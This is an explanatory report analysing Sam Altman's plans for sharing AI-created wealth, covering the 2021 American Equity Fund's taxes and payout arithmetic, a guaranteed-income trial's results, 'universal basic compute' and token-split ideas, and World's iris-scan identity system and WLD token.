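# Sam Altman's plans for sharing AI wealth after the American Equity Fund: universal basic compute, World, and the essays of 2024 and 2025

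## The 2021 plan: a yearly payment in dollars and shares

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and a former president of Y Combinator, a firm that backs start-ups. Since 2016 he has proposed several ways to share the wealth he expects artificial intelligence to create. In 2021 he proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax companies and land and pay every adult citizen a yearly sum in dollars and company shares. In 2024 he raised the idea of giving people computing power instead of money. World, an identity project he co-founded, pays people in its own cryptocurrency. In April 2026 OpenAI returned to shared ownership by proposing a public wealth fund. According to Fortune (2026), the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens. The proposals differ in what people would get, who would pay for it and who would qualify.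 This report starts with the 2021 plan because Altman attached tax rates, rules and a dollar figure to it.

### Why companies and land

In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, published on 16 March, Altman (2021) predicts that once software can do most of what people do for pay, the price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero and income will shift to the owners of companies, land and other assets. A government that relies on taxing wages would then have less and less to tax. Altman would instead tax companies, particularly those that use AI, and land, whose supply is fixed, because he expects most of the wealth to collect in these two assets.

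William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, accepted this part of the argument at a 2022 seminar with Altman, which the research group GovAI published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. Gale said the US income tax had been shifting from capital to labour, so raising it to deal with AI would mostly tax work.

Altman rejects a profits tax as a way to tax capital because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, and because such a tax sets the company against the public. If the public owns shares, he argues, everyone wants the share price to rise. He borrows his argument for taxing land from Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who proposed a tax on land values. A plot gains value mostly from what other people do around it, such as building transport links or opening businesses, so Altman thinks it fair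 that its owner should share the gain with others.

### The rules

Companies valued above a threshold that Altman did not specify would give the fund 2.5% of their market value each year. The simplest way to do this would be to issue new shares. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, since each would own a slightly smaller part of the company. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment from the fund and could spend it on anything.

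Altman anticipated that companies might try to avoid the tax by staying private or moving abroad. Private firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would therefore owe it as well as listed companies. They could let the bill build up in equity for a limited number of years until they listed, or settle in cash if they stayed private for long. A company that moved abroad would face a test based on the share of its revenue that came from America. He thought it was a larger problem that a yearly tax on market value gives companies a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it in growth, and he offers no remedy for this in the essay. Land would be hard to value because most plots do not change hands in a given year. Either federal assessors would value it, or local governments would do so and recalculate values across the whole district whenever sale prices strayed too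 far from the official estimates.

Three further rules protect the fund from its own beneficiaries and from a sudden start:

- Nobody could sell, borrow against or otherwise pledge their future payments. Without this ban a person short of money could sign away decades of payments for a lump sum.
- A constitutional amendment would fix the range within which Congress could set the rates, to stop voters from awarding themselves ever larger payments. Altman wanted the company rate to stay well below companies' average growth rate.
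- The rates would start low and reach the full 2.5% only once GDP, the country's yearly output, had grown by 50% from its level when the law passed.

### The sum

In 2021, Altman valued US companies at about $50 trillion and privately held land, excluding buildings, at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both values would roughly double within ten years and that the new taxes would reduce them by 15%. He calculated the yearly payment by dividing the tax revenue among 250 million adults.

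| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult, per year | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |
| Form of payment | shares | dollars | both |

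Altman rounds the result to $13,500. Half of it depends on the doubling. At 2021 values, with the same 15% fall, each adult would get $6,800. The calculation also includes all US companies, although the smaller ones would be exempt, and all adults, although only citizens would qualify. The first simplification raises the figure and the second lowers it, so together they may not matter much.

The phase-in matters more. Altman says people would get $13,500 "a decade from now" even if AI did not speed up growth. But he also notes that the economy took 13 years to grow by 50% to its 2019 level. At that pace, a little over 3% a year, the full rates would not yet apply after a decade, and the payment would be smaller than he states. Growth would have to average about 4% a year for the full rates to apply by then. Altman expected AI to bring extremely rapid growth, so he may not have seen a conflict,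 but the $13,500 figure depends on AI more than he acknowledges.

### How it differs from a basic income

By Altman's figures, more than 60% of the payment would arrive as company shares, which recipients would have to sell before they could spend that part. News coverage often treated the plan as a cash handout, which is only partly right. Slashdot, for example, called it "a $13,500-a-Year Basic Income" in a 2021 headline.

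A universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of need or work. The best-known American version is Andrew Yang's proposal from his 2020 presidential campaign, which would have paid every adult $1,000 a month. Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, calls it the most expansive vision of the idea. The American Equity Fund would also pay people without testing need or work. But Yang's payment was a set amount that would rise with the cost of living, while Altman's would rise and fall with the price of shares and land, so a market crash would cut everyone's income at once. Altman's plan would also make recipients part-owners of the companies that paid them.

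Altman had proposed a looser version of the idea in *American Equity*, a blog post that Quartz dates to 27 November 2017. It suggested giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US GDP. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars each and rise to a combined 10–20% of GDP by the time GDP per head had doubled. A reply on HackerNoon objected that GDP measures output and is not a fund that can be paid out. It also asked why Altman did not first try the scheme by sharing out OpenAI's equity. The 2021 essay addresses the first objection by naming two assets and a tax on each, but it does not address the second.

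At the GovAI seminar, the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked both speakers whether it matters if people get shares or their value in cash. Gale thought it would make little difference at first, but that people would be more likely to hold on to shares than to save cash, so that over ten or twenty years many households with no wealth might build some. Altman's argument was about loyalty. He said that people given $3,000 will resent Amazon's founder when the stock goes up 25%, but will be pleased if they were given a share of Amazon instead. His evidence was Silicon Valley's practice of paying staff in stock, which is suggestive at best, because an engineer with stock options can affect how the company does, while a citizen with a tiny stake in every large firm cannot.

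Gale worried that if companies and land were taxed, people would avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that he had aimed at assets that compound and are easy to value, and that yachts do little harm and don't grow much in value. He also told the seminar to take his technological forecasts seriously, but said his "economic and policy predictions are probably bad".

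### The second route: falling prices

The other half of the essay is about falling prices. Altman writes that people can come to afford a good life either by getting more money or by the things they buy getting cheaper. He calls the second the best way to make a society richer, and the essay's title refers to it. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asks the reader to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. After ten years, they would cost about a thirtieth as much.

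Altman argues that costs will fall if AI and robots do the work, because wages make up much of the cost of most goods at every stage of production. Robots that use solar power and materials from the site could build a house for little more than the cost of renting the robots, and robots built by other robots would cost even less to rent. His plan depends on these lower costs, because he concedes that redistribution will fail if housing, health care and higher education keep getting more expensive.

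Gale doubted that these particular prices would fall so fast. In work that depends on human time, productivity barely grows but wages must keep up with those elsewhere, so prices climb. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A haircut, for example, takes as long as it did 300 years ago. Health care and education are largely similar, and they are two of the three costs Altman most wants to bring down. He expects AI doctors and teachers to break the pattern. Housing is the third, and cheap robots would not lower the price of land. Altman's robot example places the house "on land you already own", and he predicts elsewhere in the essay that land will double in value. People who own no land would have to rely on the land tax and its $5,100 to help with that price.

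### The cash trial

While Altman was writing about shares, researchers were already testing cash payments with his support. In 2016, Ludden recounts, he offered to fund a basic income experiment, asking whether people with a regular cheque would "sit around and play video games" or create new things. The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the study. According to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024), OpenResearch grew out of Y Combinator while Altman was Y Combinator's president. Asia Business Daily reports that he raised $60 million for the study, including $14 million of his own money.

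*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which two nonprofits enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in northern Illinois and north central Texas. Participants had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty level. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month and served as the control group. Average household income at the start was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. That payment, $12,000 a year, was also close to what Altman had promised from the fund.

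It left out most of the population, so it was not a test of a UBI. The usual term is guaranteed income, which the Stanford Basic Income Lab applies to any programme of "regular, unconditional cash payments" (quoted in Corinth and Mayhew, 2026).

**Work.** In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' income, excluding the transfers, fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group, or a little over 5%. The share with a job fell by 4.1 percentage points when surveys and state payroll records are combined, which is the estimate the researchers prefer. Surveys alone give 2.3 points and payroll records alone give 6.6. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its income from other sources fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the freed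 time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and although they took more interest in starting a business, the researchers detected no significant rise in the number who did.

**Spending.** Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that recipients spent about $310 more a month. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) break this down into $67 more on food, $52 on rent, $50 on transport, $22 on gifts, loans and other help to people outside the household, and smaller amounts on other items. The increase was well below the extra $950 a month that recipients were given compared with the control group. Lower earnings account for around $210 of the gap, and Bartik and colleagues think most of the rest was spending their surveys missed. Savings rose a little, but so did debts, and net worth barely changed.

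**Health.** *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security in the first year, which then faded. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals and dentists more. Neither self-reports nor blood tests showed an improvement in their physical health, and the data rule out all but tiny gains. The paper also found no effect on the health of children in the household, though OpenResearch reported in 2025 that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

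The findings on work drew the most argument. The head of UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed income programmes, objected in Fortune (2024) that reporters had read a small drop in hours as laziness because of old stereotypes about the poor. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Ludden that a permanent programme might deepen a long decline in employment among some groups, and said he would rather top up the wages of low-paid workers. Gale had told the GovAI seminar two years earlier to expect a small reduction in work, and thought that people having food and shelter mattered far more. The measured effect is somewhat larger than "small", and Vivalt and colleagues call it moderate, but it is nowhere near a mass exit from work.

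It is hard to judge how much of this carries over to the American Equity Fund. Donors paid for the trial, so nobody's shares or land lost value. The recipients knew the money would stop, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. They were also poor. In an exploratory breakdown, OpenResearch found that the better-off recipients cut their earnings more and raised their spending less, and a fund for all adults would pay many people who are better off still. On the other hand, Altman designed his fund for an economy in which many wages have collapsed, where a fall in hours worked would do society much less harm. The result on net worth seems to me the most relevant to his plan. After receiving $36,000 in cash over three years, young, poor households had about as little wealth as the control group, which lends some support to paying people in assets. The trial did not test whether they would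 have kept $36,000 in shares.

On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested another form of payment. He wondered whether the future might look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income", in remarks that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quoted on 12 May. OpenResearch did not publish its first results until 21 July, so the published findings cannot have prompted the idea. Altman may well have known what they would show, however, since TechSpot reports that he told the same podcast to expect positive results soon.

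## A share of computing power in place of money

On the All-In podcast, Altman imagined a future in which "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute". Compute is the processing capacity that trains AI models and runs them for customers. As Slashdot quotes him, people would get part of AI's productivity instead of dollars, and they could use their slice, resell it or donate it to someone for cancer research. GPT-7 was hypothetical. OpenAI was then selling GPT-4, which Altman said on the same podcast cost too much to offer to free users.

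Altman had already predicted in March 2024 that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.

Altman's 2021 plan had tax rates, exemptions and a ban on selling future payments, but in his All-In remark he did not say how much compute each person would get, who would pay for the chips and electricity, whether people would have a legal right to their share, or which body would enforce it. TechSpot noted that he never elaborated, and doubted that many people would welcome compute if it replaced a monthly cash payment. He was thinking aloud, so it would be unfair to judge the remark as draft legislation, but he returned to the idea twice in 2025 and still did not say who would pay.

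### The compute budget

Altman's essay *Three Observations*, from February 2025, sets out the economics he has in mind. It makes three claims:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly compute and data. Equal steps in intelligence therefore require spending to multiply. If one step takes ten times the resources, the next takes ten times as much again.
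- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use. Altman's example is the price per token, the unit of text in which companies measure and price the use of a language model. It fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Even spread over 18 months, that is nearly 30-fold a year, so his tenfold rule is the more cautious figure.
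- When intelligence rises in a straight line, its value to society grows faster than exponentially. Altman therefore sees no reason for the exponential growth in AI investment to stop soon.

Together, the claims imply that today's level of AI will soon cost almost nothing to use, while demand for compute at the frontier will keep growing because each new advance costs more but its value rises even more. Altman supports the first claim with scaling laws, the measured relationships between resources and performance, and the second with prices. He gives no evidence for the third, which the case for endless investment depends on.

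He then writes that health and prosperity tend to improve on average as technology advances, but equality does not follow automatically. The balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and this may call for early intervention. He is open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but he adds in the same sentence that "just relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" may achieve the same thing in many ways. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* reported the compute budget as his proposal and left out this alternative. The omission matters because a budget would entitle people to something, while lowering prices would only require OpenAI to do what it already had commercial reasons to do.

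The 2025 version also differs from the podcast remark in that it would give everyone in the world computing power to use, and Altman does not mention reselling it. He writes that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. In *AI Likely to Increase Inequality, Sam Altman Admits*, published by the news site Futurism, Tangermann called the compute budget vague and pointed out that Altman's company was trying to raise another $40 billion at the time.

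### Tokens for eight billion people

Altman came closest to a detailed plan in July 2025, when the comedian Theo Von asked him how people would survive if a few companies owned the AI. In the transcript of This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), he offers two guesses. Everyone might get GPT-7 free in ChatGPT and become so productive that it would not matter who owned the "cluster", the hardware that runs the model. Or AI might create most of its value by discovering cures, energy sources and spaceships, in which case the owners of the clusters would collect most of the gains and society would need a new way to share them.

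For the second case, Altman preferred "universal basic wealth" to a universal basic income. He thought that people who merely received a dividend from AI would lack a voice in the future, and said he would want an "ownership share in whatever the AI creates". He immediately went further and spoke of "universal extreme wealth for everybody".

Altman illustrated the idea by supposing that the world's AI produces 20 quintillion tokens a year, a figure he said he was making up. Twelve quintillion would go to "the normal capitalistic system" and the other eight quintillion would be divided equally among eight billion people. They could sell their tokens or pool them, for example for an art project. Altman said each person would get 1 trillion tokens, but the division gives 1 billion, as Moneywise's *Sam Altman wants 'universal extreme wealth' for all Americans* pointed out.

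The slip changes what the plan would be worth. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 1 trillion tokens would sell for $1 million and 1 billion for $1,000. Only the larger sum looks like extreme wealth. Moneywise also quotes the economist Paul Krugman's objection that a UBI would either cost more than is politically possible or be far too small, and the token plan has the same difficulty.

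Altman invented the total of 20 quintillion tokens, but his plan to share out eight quintillion of them would give away 40% of everything the world's AI produces. For a company worth ten times its yearly revenue, the American Equity Fund's 2.5% of market value would equal 25% of revenue, and the company could pay it in new shares. Under the token split, the same company would hand over 40% of its product and still have to pay for the chips and electricity used to make it. Altman did not say what would make companies agree to this. Rajan (2026) writes in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* that the arithmetic may work better for universal wealth than for a UBI, but only with a lot of redistribution. Altman called the token plan crazy and "maybe" bad, and said only that someone should think about it more.

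### What a slice could be

Altman's phrases could describe a fixed allowance, a percentage share or a claim on profits. A fixed allowance is a set amount of use, such as a billion tokens from a model of a given ability. "Compute budget" suggests something like this. A percentage share is a fixed fraction of all capacity. In the token split, for example, each person would hold one part in 20 billion of the world's output. A claim on profits would pay out part of what AI companies earn after costs, which is what "ownership share" usually means.

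A fixed allowance loses value as the price of AI falls. In the table, each kind of slice starts with a resale value of $1,000. Altman puts the fall in price at tenfold a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The growth rates for total spending are illustrative assumptions.

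| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowance, price falls 10-fold a year | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| Fixed allowance, price falls 13-fold a year | $1,000 | $77 | $6 | $0.46 |
| Percentage share, world spending on AI doubles each year | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Percentage share, world spending on AI halves each year | $1,000 | $500 | $250 | $125 |

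Estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, the $1,000 allowance would resell for about $310 after a year and less than $100 after two, though its owner could still do as much with it as before. A fixed allowance can therefore give AI to people who could not otherwise afford it, but it cannot serve as an income unless someone keeps enlarging it.

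The resale value of a percentage share depends on total spending. If the price falls tenfold and people use 20 times as much, spending doubles and so does the value of the share. If they use only five times as much, both halve. Altman says that use rises a lot as prices fall, but not whether it rises enough to increase total spending. Figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* suggest that so far it has. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, though this is only indirect evidence because it measures what developers pay for compute, not what customers pay for AI. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so someone with a fixed percentage of it would have had 4.6 times as much to use or sell.

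The value of a share also depends on what is being divided. A share of GPT-7's capacity, unlike a share of the world's, would dwindle once customers moved to a newer model.

AI companies' profits could turn out to be large or small. In *Three Observations*, Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people hardly think about the companies that make it. If competition drives the price of AI down to its cost, a claim on AI companies' profits could pay little even while AI transforms the economy. Its holders would then benefit as consumers, like everyone else.

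### Whether compute becomes the asset to own

The argument for universal basic compute has three premises: compute will become the main productive asset, people can turn a share of it into income, and giving them compute is better than giving them cash.

Economic theory offers some support for the premise about assets. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which production needs both physical capital (hardware) and cognitive work. The hardware includes chips, robots, other machines and buildings, and either humans or AI can do the cognitive work. If AI can do every essential task, software spreads to all the available hardware, and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Hardware's share of income then rises toward 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software fall toward zero.

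This result depends on AI replacing people completely. If some essential tasks still need humans, human work stays scarce and keeps a stable share of income. Even if hardware earns nearly all income, chips are only part of that hardware. "A slice of GPT-7's compute" could also mean either ownership of the machines or a right to use the model. In this theory the lasting income goes to whoever owns the machines, so a person with only a right to use the model might hold the wrong asset.

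Growiec and colleagues conclude that the two policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are a UBI that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income, and universal basic capital, which would give everyone rights to a share of the income from capital. They favour universal basic capital partly because its payments would grow with the economy's capital stock without a government having to adjust them. By the same reasoning, a percentage share or a profit claim would be better than a fixed allowance.

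They add that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, or the effect on inequality would collapse. Whether Altman's resale rule would cause this depends on what people could sell, which he has not specified. Selling this year's tokens is like spending a dividend, while selling the right to all future tokens is like selling the shares themselves.

### Turning compute into income

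People could earn from compute by using AI to make things to sell. Their earnings would depend on what they knew and whom they knew. Altman predicts in *Three Observations* that agency, wilfulness and determination will be extremely valuable, which implies that people with equal amounts of compute would earn very different amounts. The Decoder argues that unequal power and knowledge can persist even if nearly everyone has access to enormous intellectual capacity. The cash trial produced no significant rise in new businesses, which is another small reason to doubt that people would earn money from compute this way.

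One reply is that better models require less skill to use, since someone with an AI agent that can run a whole project may need to supply only the goal. But the LessWrong post *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von* accepts Altman's claim that AI will soon be able to do his job, and asks why anyone should then expect people to keep a meaningful role. It concludes that even handing out a large percentage of the world's compute, under ideal conditions, would not give people the agency Altman promises. A defender could answer that shareholders do not need to be useful either. That is a fair defence of income from ownership, but not of the promise of agency, which was Altman's reason for preferring wealth to a monthly cheque.

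People with no use for compute could sell it. If governments paid for extra capacity and gave it all away, billions of sellers would flood the market. This is less of a problem under Altman's 40% split, which would mainly change who received the money. The same chips would produce the same number of tokens, and companies would have tried to sell them anyway.

The harder problem is that sellers would compete with the company that runs the model. No buyer would pay more for a resold token than the provider charges, and whoever ran the resale market would probably take a fee. If OpenAI gave everyone GPT-7 for free in ChatGPT, as in Altman's other guess, few people would pay for someone else's share of it. Recipients' income would then depend on the provider's prices. As Rajan points out about giving people wealth, those who need money most will probably spend it. Many recipients would therefore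 sell their compute as it arrived and never build up the wealth that Altman wants them to have.

### Compute or cash

Weeks objects in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that nobody can pay rent with compute. Cash covers rent and groceries, and it can even fund a campaign against the people whose taxes provided it. The problem may be worst for housing, since Altman himself expects land prices to rise as other prices fall.

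Resale addresses this objection because recipients can turn their compute into cash, minus the cost of selling it. If the rules forbid resale, compute is worth less than its market price to anyone who would rather have bought something else. Altman seems to see the appeal of cash. TechSpot quotes him as saying in the same All-In interview that "if you could just give people money, they would make good decisions".

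A grant in kind sometimes works better than money. *What research commons can learn from UBI* argues that AI safety researchers are held back less by a lack of money than by poor access to specific resources, such as time on the right hardware or models too expensive to train alone. Giving them those resources directly removes a step. But unlike most people, these researchers already know what they would do with compute. Former US labor secretary Robert Reich, quoted by Knight (2026) in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, says AI's gains could also fund childcare, elder care and health care through wealth taxes. Those are also benefits in kind, but far more people need them.

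The best argument for compute is that it could insure people against losing their wages. A fixed cash payment stays the same when AI takes someone's job, but a percentage share of compute could rise in value, because the same progress that makes workers less valuable makes hardware more valuable. Growiec and colleagues cite a similar argument by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who see broad ownership of AI companies as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. As AI got cheaper, it would replace more workers, and a fixed allowance of compute would lose its resale value just as those workers lost their pay.

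Shares in chipmakers, data centres and AI companies could provide much of this insurance, and they already have working markets and settled legal rights. Compute has an advantage over shares mainly if it stays scarce while AI companies' profits stay low, or if access to AI becomes so important that people need a guaranteed minimum.

Advocates of a basic income have put little emphasis on the difference between compute and cash. Knight, writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, reports that Altman now favours universal basic compute or public wealth funds because he thinks fixed cash payments alone are not enough. Knight presents this as one of several calls for a basic income by AI leaders, without asking whether compute would serve the same purpose.

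### Depending on the provider

TechSpot expected a compute scheme to draw the same scrutiny as Worldcoin, especially if OpenAI controlled it. Weeks describes the problem as the difference between a citizen and a customer. Voters can change the taxes and rules behind a government cheque, but people who live off an allowance of GPT-7 would have no such say if OpenAI changed its prices, restricted certain uses or retired the model.

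A reader commenting on Slashdot's report compared Altman's interest in the idea to the farm lobby's interest in welfare programmes that buy its products. Whether the comparison is fair depends on who pays. If governments bought tokens at the listed price and gave them away, much of the tax money would go to AI companies. Growiec and colleagues find that a capital tax reduces inequality when the proceeds fund a UBI and increases it when they subsidise AI. A compute grant differs from a subsidy because people could resell it, but it would have some of the same effect. The comparison would fail if the companies had to give up 40% of their output for nothing, because they would then be paying for the scheme.

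A better design would let people spend their allowance with any provider, like a voucher. They could also run models themselves. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier, so people would have an alternative if a provider treated them badly. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that many at OpenAI expected to give people more control, including by releasing more open-source models. But more recently, in October 2026, *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that he sees no sense in people running their own models on their computers at home.

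Any plan to give everyone on Earth a share would also need a way to identify each person. Otherwise, one person could register ten times and collect ten shares. No government keeps a list of all eight billion people, but when Altman proposed dividing the world's tokens among them, World was already scanning irises to make sure nobody signed up twice.

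## World: identifying each person once and paying them in a new currency

The US government could largely rely on its existing records of adult citizens to pay the American Equity Fund's $13,500. A worldwide payment would be more vulnerable to people registering twice, and AI makes this fraud easier because it can now produce a convincing face, voice and identity document for a person who does not exist. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who has not registered before, without needing to establish their name or nationality. World, known as Worldcoin until 2024, does this by scanning irises, and pays many of the people it scans in WLD, its own cryptocurrency.

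### From basic income to "proof of human"

Altman began the project in 2019 and recruited Max Novendstern and Alex Blania as founding members, according to Fortune (2023). Blania is chief executive of Tools for Humanity, which develops the scanner and the app, and Altman is its chairman. A separate body, the World Foundation, oversees the project and sells WLD to investors.

According to Fortune, the founders first presented Worldcoin as a company focused on UBI, with tokens as the reward for a scan. By the public launch on 24 July 2023, they had become more careful. In *Introducing Worldcoin*, Blania and Altman (2023) wrote that the project could, if successful, "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI". They did not say which AI companies would fund it, how much it would pay or when. Altman also linked the project to UBI in a Reuters interview that week, because AI would do "more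 and more of the work". The interview is preserved in Basic Income Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman launches Worldcoin crypto UBI project*.

Later documents emphasize other goals. In a one-page summary, World (2025) gives its mission as "Accelerate every human" and says it wants everyone to benefit from the age of AI. The Worldcoin Foundation's April 2026 press release, *The New World ID* (2026), offers "proof of human, finance and connection" and does not mention UBI.

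### From an eye to a World ID

Registration and use involve five steps:

1. A person looks into the Orb, a ball-shaped camera. It photographs their irises and checks that it is facing a live human and not a picture.
2. Software on the Orb turns the pattern of the iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. Two codes from the same eye agree almost everywhere. Codes from different eyes agree on only about half their digits, as two series of coin tosses would.
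3. The Orb encrypts the code and sends it to several computers, which compare it with the codes of everyone who registered earlier. A close match means the person has been here before.
4. If there is no match, the person's phone creates a secret key, and the system adds a public value derived from that key to a list of verified members. This gives the person a World ID.
5. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that its key belongs to someone on the list without revealing to whom.

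The last step alone would let an anonymous member claim the same payment repeatedly. The phone therefore also sends a number called a nullifier, which it calculates from the secret key and the action, such as claiming the March grant. A second claim by the same person would produce the same nullifier, so the system would reject it. A different action produces an unrelated number, so two websites cannot use nullifiers to link their records of the same visitor.

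The original design stored a World ID on the device the person enrolled with. Version 4, released in April 2026, gives people a recoverable account that works on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

The cryptography cannot show who is holding the phone. Fortune (2023) reported black-market sales of World IDs and thefts of the logins that operators used to sign people up. Worldcoin said it had upgraded its security. ID sales are a serious problem for a UBI because someone who buys a hundred IDs can collect a hundred incomes, even though each ID came from scanning a different person's eyes. Altman's 2021 plan dealt with the same danger by forbidding people to sell their future payments. Account recovery may help a little, since a buyer now risks the seller taking the ID back.

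Comparing everyone with everyone also gets harder as the membership grows, because registering *n* people takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. World said in 2025 that its system could make 50 million comparisons a second. If each comparison checks one pair of people, the system could have processed 12 million members in under three weeks, but eight billion would take it about 20,000 years. World can shorten that time by adding machines, though the expense rises with the square of the membership.

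Wrongful refusals also become more likely as membership grows. If the codes of two different people match by accident with probability *p*, the system will wrongly turn away a newcomer to a list of *n* members with a probability of roughly *np*. To keep that probability at one in a hundred with eight billion members, *p* must be about one in 800 billion. Eye disorders may reduce accuracy further, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. A wrongful refusal is a nuisance on a dating app, but it is much more serious if a World ID is the only way to collect an income.

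### What the network keeps

Tools for Humanity says the Orb holds a person's data only in temporary memory, deletes it after the check and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's phone. That is true of the images, as far as the company describes its system, but the network still has to keep something derived from every iris to recognise a person who comes back.

World used to store the iris codes themselves. In May 2024 it moved them to a system called secure multi-party computation and, as Biometric Update reported, deleted the old database. The new system splits each code into secret shares, which different parties hold. In a simplified version, someone could split the number 7 into 19 and −12 and give one part to each of two people. If the parts were chosen randomly, neither person would learn anything about the 7, but they could still do sums with their parts and combine the results. World's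 computers use this method to calculate how much two iris codes differ without reassembling either code.

The first version used two computing parties. Least Authority's *World* (2024) describes an audit, completed that November, of a second version with three parties and a different way of splitting the codes. After a further change in 2025, the project's own organisations, the World Foundation and Tools for Humanity, run none of the computers that compare the codes. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the blockchain company Nethermind stores the data and runs the system with universities in Erlangen-Nuremberg, Berkeley and South Korea. The revised system reveals only whether two codes match, while the earlier one revealed more.

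### What a verified person has received

People who verified before the 2023 launch could claim 25 WLD, and at first anyone verified could also claim 1 WLD a week. Someone who claimed the 25 WLD and then the weekly amount for a year at that rate would have had 77 WLD. World has since changed the amounts several times and varies them by country, so this total is an example of what an early member could get, not an average.

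WLD peaked at about $11.70 in March 2024. By 24 October 2026 it had fallen about 96%, to $0.4669, according to EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Slides 13.44% to $0.4669 in Latest Snapshot* (2026). It had lost a fifth of its value in the previous four days.

| | At the March 2024 peak | At the October 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 WLD | $293 | $12 |
| 77 WLD, the first-year total | $901 | $36 |
| First-year total as a share of $13,500 | 6.7% | 0.3% |
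| WLD needed for $13,500 | about 1,150 | about 28,900 |

Even at the peak price, a year of grants was worth less than a month of the payments Altman proposed in 2021, and holders had to sell at the right moment to get that much. At the October price, a year of grants would be worth about a day of those payments.

A higher price would not make the idea work, because there are too few tokens. World's whitepaper caps the supply at 10 billion WLD for the first 15 years. It reserves 75% for the community, mostly for users, and 25% for insiders: 13.5% for investors in Tools for Humanity, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% for the company's reserve. If the community's 7.5 billion tokens were divided among the world's eight billion people, each would get 0.94 WLD, worth 44 cents in October. To give each person $13,500 once, WLD would have to trade at $14,400. The full supply would then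 be worth $144 trillion, compared with the roughly $50 trillion that Altman estimated in 2021 for all US companies combined.

### Where the value comes from

A tax moves wealth from taxpayers to recipients, whereas World issues new tokens that are worth only what buyers will pay for them. A user who sells WLD to pay for groceries gets the money from a buyer who usually hopes to resell the tokens for more. If most recipients sold at once, as people who need an income would, the price would fall.

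The American Equity Fund would also have paid people in something newly issued, company shares, at the expense of existing holders. But a share carries a claim on a company's assets and future profits, so the 2021 plan would have taken something valuable from shareholders. WLD gives its holders no claim on the profits of OpenAI or any other AI company. For the UBI to be "AI-funded", somebody would have to link WLD to those profits, for example by charging AI companies for identity checks and passing the fees to token holders.

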